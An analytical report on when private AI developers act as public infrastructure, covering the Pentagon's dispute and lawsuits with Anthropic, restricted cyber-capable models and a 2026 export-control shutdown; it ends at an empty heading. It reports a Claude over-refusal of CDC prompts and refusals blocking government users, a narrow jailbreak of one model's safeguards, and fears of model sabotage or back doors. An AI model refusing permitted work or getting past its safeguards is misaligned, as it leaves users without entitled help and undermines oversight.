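# When a private AI developer should be treated as strategic infrastructure

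## What it means for a private AI company to act as a public institution

An AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models and sells access to them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Their customers now include armed forces, school systems, hospitals, security teams and ordinary employers. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out in 2026 that the US government depends on Anthropic while openly at odds with it.

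The state and the public may make special demands of a product once it becomes infrastructure. *Infrastructural Ordering* (Schramm, 2026) defines infrastructures as "systems that others must rely on to act" and does not count wide use alone. Billions of people use products that nobody would call infrastructure. When others must rely on a company's systems in this way, it starts to look like a quasi-public institution, meaning a private company that people expect to meet some duties of a public body because public functions rely on it.

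### The layers of AI supply

A nurse who dictates notes to an AI tool depends on several different businesses, starting with a chip factory. Narechania and Sitaraman's *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* sorts these businesses into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications.

Nvidia designs most of the chips that do the arithmetic for AI, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that TSMC needs. Weymouth's *Digital Disintegration* (2025) puts Nvidia's share of the graphics processors in data centres at 92 percent and TSMC's share of contract chipmaking at 65 percent. Cloud companies fill data centres with these chips and rent out the computing power. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud dominate this market, and switching between them can be difficult and costly, according to the Washington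 Center for Equitable Growth's *The AI Technology Stack* (2025). Training produces a model, which is a very large file of numbers used to turn a request into an answer. Applications, such as ChatGPT or the nurse's note-taking tool, are what most people see. Some companies work at several of these layers, and Google works at all four.

A customer that depends on an AI model can replace the cloud that hosts it more easily than the model itself. Anthropic sells its Claude models directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If one of those clouds goes down, a customer with an account at another can send the same request to the same model. If Anthropic retires the model, a second cloud gives the customer some extra time at most, because Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the versions they run themselves. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page,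 the company gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, and requests to the model fail after that. On November 23, 2026, it told developers that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027.

The customer can then move to another model, but the new one will not behave quite like the old one. It may refuse different requests, interpret an instruction differently or make other mistakes. *The AI Decision Brief*, by cioinsights, says that a process that stays online while its judgements change "has only avoided an outage". This is commentary rather than measurement, but Anthropic also advises customers to test replacements thoroughly, well before the retirement date.

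### Functional centrality

Functional centrality is the degree to which an important activity would stop or worsen if one company's service disappeared. In a town with one water company and ten bakeries, the bakeries may employ more people and take in more money, but the water company is more functionally central. If one bakery closes, its customers can go to another, but if the water stops, all ten bakeries stop too, along with the clinic and the school.

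A water company's position as a public institution depends on how important the activities it supports are, how many people rely on it, whether they have a substitute, and how long a repair would take. It also depends on whether one failure can harm everyone it serves at the same time, as a contaminated main can. The same factors apply to an AI developer.

An AI model's importance depends on what it is used for. The same model may draft birthday messages and screen payments for fraud. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, therefore starts from each service that a firm must keep running and asks how badly that service would suffer without its AI component. However, assessing each use separately can understate the firm's dependence on a single developer. The developer may support a dozen functions, none of them critical alone, and the firm would lose them all at once if that developer's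 service stopped.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together hold 80 percent of the market for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build applications. Their market share probably overstates how much those companies depend on any one of them. According to the same paper, most application developers keep live backups with other providers, so the failure of one provider's models would not take down every product built on them.

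Substitutability is how quickly, cheaply and completely users can replace one supplier with another. Shelby calls an AI component substitutable if a firm could adopt a different model within acceptable time and effort, and degradable if the firm could fall back on something worse, such as staff or fixed rules. If neither is possible, the component is irreducible, and the service fails when the component does. A customer-service chatbot is degradable as long as the company keeps a call centre with enough staff. Once the company lets those staff go, the chatbot becomes irreducible, even if the call centre is still the official fallback and the software hasn't changed.

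*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) offers a rough way to estimate the burden of switching models, which is to compare the current model's score on the ability a task needs with that of the best model from another company. The gap understates the burden because it leaves out the security and legal reviews that a switch also requires. Some users can avoid having to switch by running a model on their own machines, where its developer cannot retire it, though a vendor may still control what the software is permitted to do. Nvidia and Microsoft announced a chip in May 2026 that lets a home computer run a model of 120 billion parameters, which Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) describes as approaching frontier capability.

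Time to recover normally means hours of outage. It is harder to measure for AI, because a model can get worse without going down. Shelby describes a lending model that scores every application on time but becomes less accurate as the mix of applicants changes. An unannounced update by the developer can have the same effect. The monitoring screens show a healthy service throughout, and repairs cannot begin until someone notices the fault, so the failure may last far longer than an ordinary outage.

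A common failure occurs when one fault, attack or decision at a supplier harms many users at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that a small number of models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education. A flaw in one of these models can spread to everything built on it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) also counts a non-technical event, a regulator's decision to pull a model from the market, as a possible cause.

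Buying from several vendors reduces risk less than it appears to. If all of them build on one model, the risk from that model remains. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) makes this point about insurers. Even models from different developers may share weaknesses, because separately trained systems seem to process information in similar ways. Sharing a model also has a benefit, since every customer who adopts a new version gets the developer's repairs.

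Schramm's test for infrastructure is stricter than functional centrality. Others must depend on the system, often across domains as different as war and commerce, and must be unable in practice to switch. The operator must also be able to constrain their actions on a global scale. A supplier whose failure would paralyse one hospital group has high functional centrality for that group but fails the test. Schramm also follows the scholars Susan Leigh Star and Karen Ruhleder in asking "when—not what—is an infrastructure". A system can gain or lose this status depending on who relies on it and for what.

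A developer's functional centrality is hard to see in advance. Cohen's *Public Utility for What?* explains that people grow so used to infrastructure that they notice how much they depend on it only when it breaks. Any estimate of a developer's centrality made before a serious outage is therefore partly a guess.

### Size and dangerous capability

Arguments for special duties on AI companies often conflate how big a company is, how much others depend on it and how dangerous its models are. A company can have any one of these properties without the others.

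Size is the easiest criterion to measure. Moini's *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars* reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from about $4 billion in mid-2025 to $19 billion by early 2026. This growth shows that customers are buying, but not whether they could buy elsewhere. In Schramm's view, a large online shop may have no infrastructural role if shoppers and sellers can leave it. A ten-person company would have such a role if it made the only software that a region's ambulance dispatchers could use to assign calls.

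Capability risk is the harm a model could do through its abilities, whether or not anyone depends on it. If a laboratory trained a model that was very good at breaking into computer networks, then locked it away and sold nothing, nobody would depend on the model, but a thief who copied it might do great damage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* uses the release of Anthropic's Mythos model to make this distinction for insurers. The model's new abilities alone could change the risks that everyone else faced, even without a malfunction.

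Confusing dependence on a model with the danger of its abilities leads to the wrong remedy. Backup suppliers and advance notice of withdrawal make dependence safer, but they do not address dangerous abilities, for which governments would look to testing and limits on access. The remedies can also conflict. An order that takes a dangerous model off the market in an afternoon protects the public from its abilities, but if hospitals rely on that model, the order also causes the failure that continuity planning is supposed to prevent.

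### What separates a public body from a private firm

A public body acts under a statute that creates it, gives it a task and usually does not let it abandon the task because the work has become unprofitable. A constitution also limits how it may treat people. A US public school, for example, must respect its students' freedom of speech and give them some kind of hearing before it expels them, while the US Constitution places neither duty on a private tutoring company. Public bodies must also publish budgets and answer requests for records. Courts can overturn their decisions for lack of authority or lack of reasons, and voters can remove the politicians in charge.

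A private firm chooses its purpose, picks its customers within the limits of contract and discrimination law, and keeps most of its records private. It answers to its owners, and to courts when it breaks a contract or a general law. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. However, the public has no vote in these companies and cannot sue to enforce that purpose.

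The main check on a private firm is the chance that its customers will leave. Schramm argues that competition, consumer choice and corporate governance all presuppose this option and lose their force where users cannot switch. This is why functional centrality bears on public duties. A customer who cannot leave loses the main protection of the market without gaining any of the protections of public law. A ministry or a large hospital can write some protections into its contract, but pupils and patients are not parties to it.

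Governments have depended on private technology firms before. Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* traces this dependence to the reforms of the 1980s and 1990s, when many rich countries handed their digital systems to contractors and gradually lost the expertise to run them themselves. One of its examples is Britain's Horizon scandal, in which the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers using evidence from a contractor's faulty accounting software.

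Some companies voluntarily imitate public safeguards. Meta set up an Oversight Board to review its decisions about users' posts, and Schramm credits the board with bringing some accountability, although it has no power over the company's business model. Public control would not settle everything either. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) observe that due process, the duty to give reasons and judicial review all assume that a human official made the decision. They also warn of an "analogy trap", in which calling AI infrastructure brings in the rules for infrastructure and hides whatever does not fit them. They propose treating some AI systems as actors in society alongside people, states and enterprises, which goes much further than the problem of dependence requires.

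### The claim of quasi-sovereign power

Some scholars hold that large technology companies have acquired something close to sovereignty, the supreme authority states claim over their territory. In 2017 the legal scholar Frank Pasquale argued in LPE Project's *From Territorial to Functional Sovereignty* that these companies govern functions rather than territory. Amazon, for instance, settles disputes between buyers and sellers that might otherwise go to a small claims court. The political scientist Ian Bremmer made a broader claim in 2021, set out in GZERO Media's *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, that a handful of companies had gained enough power to take control of societies, economies and even national security from states.

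Weymouth applies the idea to AI, calling the leading firms "digital warlords" whose power lies in deciding who gets access and on what terms. Nvidia owns the programming interface that most AI development relies on, and OpenAI writes terms of use that apply worldwide. The usual precedent is the East India Company, a private firm that taxed and governed millions of people and, as Schramm notes, commanded more than 200,000 troops in the late eighteenth century.

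SpaceX's Starlink satellite network kept Ukraine online after the Russian invasion of 2022. Elon Musk, who controls the company, then decided it would not support a Ukrainian attack on Russian forces in Crimea. Accounts differ on whether he cut the connection or declined to switch it on. Bremmer's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* gives the second version and adds that even the Pentagon could not change Musk's mind. In either case, a private individual made a decision that would normally fall to a government.

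There are good reasons to doubt the larger claim. AI developers do not collect taxes or command troops, and they need land, electricity and chips that states can withhold. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) cites the scholar Susana Coroado as a sceptic. She does not expect technology companies to replace states, but thinks their wealth may let them capture or ignore political power. EUIdeas' *Between retreat and return* finds no clear sign that the state is retreating, and treats the companies' concentrated power as a main cause of governments' recent push for "digital sovereignty". Singh and Reuel reject the idea that states and companies are simply rivals, since governments subsidise and promote AI companies that strengthen those governments in return. Bremmer has moved in a similar direction and now worries most about companies and states fusing.

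Schramm's description of these companies as "neither merely private firms nor plausibly emergent sovereigns" fits the evidence better than "sovereignty", which probably claims too much. They have the power to withhold a service, and that power is stronger when the service is harder to replace. Musk's decision mattered because no other network could readily step in; by March 2025, SpaceX had launched about half of all the satellites ever deployed. It is less clear how hard AI models are to replace. When Anthropic refused some of the Pentagon's demands in early 2026, OpenAI quickly moved to fill the gap, but the US military could not promptly replace Claude and kept using it during that year's attacks on Iran.

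## Defence: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

### How Claude entered classified work

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, started using Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic made for national security customers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next, most of which the company and the government agree on.

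The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allowed the company to support classified projects. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million. Defence contractors were also building Claude into their own products for the government.

Anthropic handed a finished model to the department or a main contractor, and after that it could not see the military's prompts, change the model or shut it down. Apart from what it had trained into the model, its only control was a usage policy, a set of contract terms that it had no technical means to enforce. The military's version was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software picks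 a target and launches a strike on its own.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform. It told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, required such a clause in all the department's AI contracts.

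Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company refused to allow autonomous weapons because Claude was not yet reliable enough for them and a mistake could be grave. It refused to allow mass surveillance partly because it believed AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address, so a lawful use could still do the harm the company feared.

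A military operation then made the talks harder. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports that Anthropic gave the court identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the episode made the department doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei assured the department that the company did not object to that use.

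Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the military and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

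Negotiations continued anyway. On March 4, the day Anthropic received its formal designation letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The Defense Production Act threat

At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth also warned that the department might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, attended the meeting and described it to the court, and the government did not dispute her account.

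Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Its best-known power lets the president require a company to accept contracts needed for national defence and fill them ahead of other orders. In 2020 the government used this power to get ventilators from General Motors.

Anthropic was already supplying Claude, and Hegseth wanted different terms, not just priority over other customers. The regulations for priority orders generally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. An order to retrain Claude to refuse less would have gone further, because it would have required the company to make a product it did not sell. The government chose the designations instead, so the dispute never tested the Act's limits.

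### The two procurement statutes

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws at once. Their wording is similar, but they differ in whom they cover and what they allow.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law, passed out of concern that a global technology industry exposed the military to attack | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
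| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" an information-technology product |
| What officials must find | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
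| Whom officials must notify | Committees of Congress | The supplier, who may respond; officials may delay this in an urgent case |
| What officials may do | Exclude the supplier from national security systems | Bar the agency's contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts for the agency's work |
| Where Anthropic sued | A federal district court in California | The D.C. Circuit, the only court that may review such a decision |

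Section 3252 does not let the Secretary stop other agencies from buying from a company or require every defence contractor to cut ties with it, though Trump and Hegseth had announced both measures against Anthropic.

### The California case

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued an injunction on March 26 that suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the § 3252 designation. The department could still switch to another supplier by ordinary means.

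Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The government's entire written justification was a four-page memo by Michael, which warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war or hide a back door in it. By August the government had backed away from these warnings, because Anthropic had no access to the models once the military had installed them. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it distrusted Anthropic, and much of the evidence for this was that the company had criticised the department in public. Michael had written that the risk grew as the company acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

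The judge concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for protected speech, and the Fifth by giving it no hearing beforehand. The designation also did not meet the requirements of § 3252, because officials had no articulable reason to think that Anthropic would sabotage its model. Calvert (2026), in *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, took the ruling as a warning to officials who make flimsy security allegations against businesses and attack them on social media.

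### The D.C. Circuit case

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was more sympathetic to the government. On April 8 it refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains vital AI during a conflict. They agreed to hear the case quickly, and NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes them as saying it raised "novel and difficult questions".

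On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the department in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. They read "any person" to include a well-meaning American company, and "manipulate" to require no bad motive. Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and those refusals had stopped government users more than once. The argument over the operation abroad had then left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

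Anthropic had argued that it had no back door or kill switch. The majority answered that the military will need new versions of Claude, and that Anthropic shapes each one through training. This is true, but the department and its cloud providers test every new version before they approve it for operations, and Lin found nothing in the government's record to explain why those tests would miss a hidden change. Tests can miss things in any developer's model, and OpenAI and Google also train their models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reasoning seems to apply to them too.

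Anthropic's other arguments also failed. The law requires considering whether less intrusive measures were available, and the majority accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break without studying every contractor's use of Claude. It also held that the lack of advance notice had done no harm, because Anthropic had since raised its objections with the department, which rejected them.

On free speech, the majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. Lin had found that the department was punishing criticism, and one piece of her evidence counts against the majority's view. Government lawyers had said they feared that Anthropic could secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, in which case signing it would not have removed the risk.

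Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Whitford (2026) reported for the news service MLex that she had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. Henderson read "manipulate" in the statute as covering only deliberate and deceptive subversion, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". On that reading, the statute does not cover a contractor that openly enforces a limit on how customers use its product. Henderson also warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her reading fits the list of verbs better, though the majority has a point that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law has "an adversary".

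The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. One designation is therefore void, but the other is in force and is enough to keep Claude out of the department's contracts.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own wording indicated that it had different threats in mind. The court had not answered by November 20. That day Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably take the case because it had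 reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The § 4713 designation stays in force unless the full court intervenes.

### How far the military depended on Claude

Civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it at once, and the Treasury removed it within about a week. One of Anthropic's partners moved a contract with the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model.

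The department's chief information officer gave the military much longer, setting a limit of 180 days that ran until about the start of September. Hegseth said Anthropic would keep supplying its services for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. By April the department had ended its contracts with Anthropic and begun removing Claude, but it had also used Claude in that year's attacks on Iran.

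These deadlines measure dependence only roughly. Officials may have allowed more or less time than a replacement took, and a civilian agency may have given up a tool it badly missed because the president told it to. Still, the gap between a week and six months suggests that Claude was much harder to remove from military systems than from office computers.

Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors to choose from, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. But a new model has to pass the department's tests before it can be used on a classified network, and Anthropic's clearance had taken 18 months. Contractors that had built products around Claude also had to rework them, as their trade associations told the California court.

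The department depends on developers for improvements as well as access. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) explains that the department must get intellectual property rights from its contractors before it can modify or upgrade military AI systems. Without those rights, it might keep an old model running but would have to return to the developer for a better one. The D.C. Circuit majority had this in mind when it wrote that the department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber".

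Anthropic depended on the government too. A supplier that is hard to replace can still be in a weak position if its customer is the US government. Anthropic told the California court that full enforcement of the bans could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than 100 corporate customers contacted it, worried about being associated with the company. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

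### Whether an indispensable supplier may refuse a lawful use

The government's best argument is that, in a democracy, Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and elected leaders and their appointees decide what it should do within those limits. A company that adds its own restrictions takes part of that decision away from them, and a larger part when the military has no ready substitute. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a "mission-critical" vendor keeping control over lawful military uses.

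According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. Anthropic was offering to relax its limits, but a commander mid-operation would still have had to wait for a phone call. The government also cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. This is weak evidence about Claude Gov, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

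Anthropic's best argument is that it knows where its product fails. Claude can pick the wrong target even in a lawful strike. The company had stated its limits openly, and the department had worked within them for two years without treating them as a security risk. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms, and objects only to the use of a law against sabotage.

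This argument works better for weapons than for surveillance. Anthropic is well placed to judge whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets, which is an engineering question, but it has no special authority on the political question of whether the law protects Americans well enough from AI surveillance. But "lawful" is a looser limit than it sounds when a technology is new. Courts may take years to rule on a practice, and until then the department's own lawyers would largely decide what the clause allows.

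Amodei's offer to help with a transition is worth less the more the military depends on Claude. If replacing Claude takes six months, a refusal that takes effect tomorrow leaves the military without a replacement for six months. That is a good reason to require long notice and continued service on the existing terms while the customer switches, but a much weaker reason to make the company accept new uses that it ruled out from the start. A general duty to serve every customer comes from public utility law, and neither procurement statute imposes one.

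### Whether a company can be both vital and a risk

Lin thought the government had contradicted itself. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

The claims that Claude is vital and that it is a risk are compatible in principle. A town's only water company would be both if it reserved the right to refuse water for some kinds of fire, and government lawyers could say the same of Claude.

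If officials were unsure which tasks Claude would refuse, it made sense to keep using it for six months while they found a replacement, since they could tolerate a known problem for a while. But leaving Claude on military systems during a war, or continuing to negotiate a new contract with Anthropic, made little sense if they feared sabotage. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the same department, had begun to deploy Anthropic's newest model, Mythos.

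The government's position is therefore coherent under § 4713 as the D.C. Circuit majority reads it, because uncertainty about refusals is enough to satisfy that statute. It is not coherent under § 3252, which requires an adversary.

Even under § 4713, the more vital a supplier is, the more reason officials have to look for a milder measure than expulsion. The department could have kept Claude for tasks that neither ban covered, such as analysing foreign intelligence, and bought another model for the rest. Lin found nothing in the record to show which less intrusive measures, if any, the department had considered.

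## Cybersecurity: restricted models and the June 2026 shutdown order

In April 2026, the National Security Agency reportedly began to deploy Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that finds software flaws and works out how to exploit them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), only the most skilled human experts are better at this. The company did not offer the model to the public. It first gave access to about 50 organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool.

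A private company decided who could use the model, and organisations that wanted it had to persuade that company. Health ministries make this kind of decision when a vaccine is scarce.

### Why early access matters

A software flaw is most dangerous after attackers learn of it and before users install a fix. AI models help both attackers and defenders find flaws, but defenders have more to do afterward. They have to confirm that the flaw is real, write a fix that breaks nothing else, and get it onto every affected machine. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes this work as the new bottleneck. If both sides received a powerful model on the same day, attackers would probably be ready first, so even a few weeks' head start is valuable to defenders.

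Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, just by connecting to it. It also found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers have fixed both. Anthropic said its first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June.

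Suppose researchers use an AI model to find a critical flaw in a programming language that much of the web runs on. They report it privately, and the language's maintainers start working on a fix. If news of the flaw leaks before the fix is ready, attackers with similar models can look for the same flaw, and website owners may have to limit access to their sites until they install the fix.

An attacker who found a software flaw first would keep it secret, so the maintainers might not learn of it until the attacks began. Defenders who get the model early have a chance to find and repair the flaw before then.

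### Whom Anthropic chose

Anthropic called its programme Project Glasswing. The launch partners were the cloud companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and Apple, Cisco and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

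On June 2 Anthropic announced that it was expanding Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. The Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic wrote that a successful attack on any new partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

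This is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool. Repairing one widely used program protects everyone who runs it, including a small-town water company that would never qualify on its own. But it doesn't help with software that only that water company uses.

The criterion also leaves a lot to Anthropic's judgement. The company made the estimates itself, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which were among the first partners, also sell Claude through their clouds. Almost anyone would have chosen those three, because so much of the world depends on their software, but choices among less obvious candidates are harder to check. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Anthropic had no duty to publish its rules or give reasons to those it turned away, as a public body allocating something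 scarce generally does.

OpenAI has a similar system. It vets security researchers and organisations, and gave those it approved a less restricted version of GPT-5.5. Axios pointed out that selective access benefits both companies commercially, because they can sell a dangerous ability while controlling who has it.

In June, Anthropic acknowledged that its programme was too small, writing that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, when only about 200 organisations were in the programme. In April it had suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for such work. It has since offered $35 million in credits to groups that help open-source maintainers, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. In October it widened the route by which security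 teams can apply for access. Anthropic still decides who qualifies for its *Cyber Verification Program*, which is open to paying customers and now has three levels of access, all of which include a Mythos model.

### The order of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners, and Fable 5 went to everyone. Fable 5 came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous requests. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

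The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others tested these safeguards before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests, though the British institute made progress towards one.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department administers export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Giving a foreign national access can count as an export even inside the United States, and the order covered foreign nationals living there, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm briefing *AI Company Anthropic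 Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards that could give users help with some cybersecurity tasks. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company replied that the bypass was narrow and that other public models could do the same things without a bypass. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, developers could hardly release anything, because nobody yet knows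 how to prevent every jailbreak. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the process to be transparent, set out in statute and based on technical facts.

Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the bypass, later reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the most serious result. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford who also works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of the research and found no risk beyond those of other public models, according to the Winnipeg Free Press's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). The government gave no public technical explanation, so it may have had information that Anthropic and Stamos lacked. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing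 Nationalize AI Labs?* raises the possibility that officials had classified information about Chinese access to Mythos, but calls this unlikely to be the main reason for the order.

The order also did not fit the concern about bypassing safeguards well. It would have let Americans keep access if Anthropic had been able to separate them from other users, but an American criminal could use a bypass as easily as a foreign one. The order covered Mythos 5 too, even though Glasswing partners had no need for a bypass because Anthropic had already lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for them.

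Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, collected the first reactions to the order. Some suspected the administration was punishing Anthropic again after the Pentagon dispute. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on the company or came from extreme hawkishness about national security. Others blamed Anthropic's publicity about how dangerous Mythos was. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

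### How access returned

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, to find and deal with security risks, and to help write standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic listed further commitments. It promised to give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, to supply staff and computing power for government tests, and to share its threat reports with the government before publishing them.

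Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. But the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding, so the fix inconveniences ordinary programmers, even though the bypass had, by Anthropic's account, exposed no unusual ability.

### What customers lost

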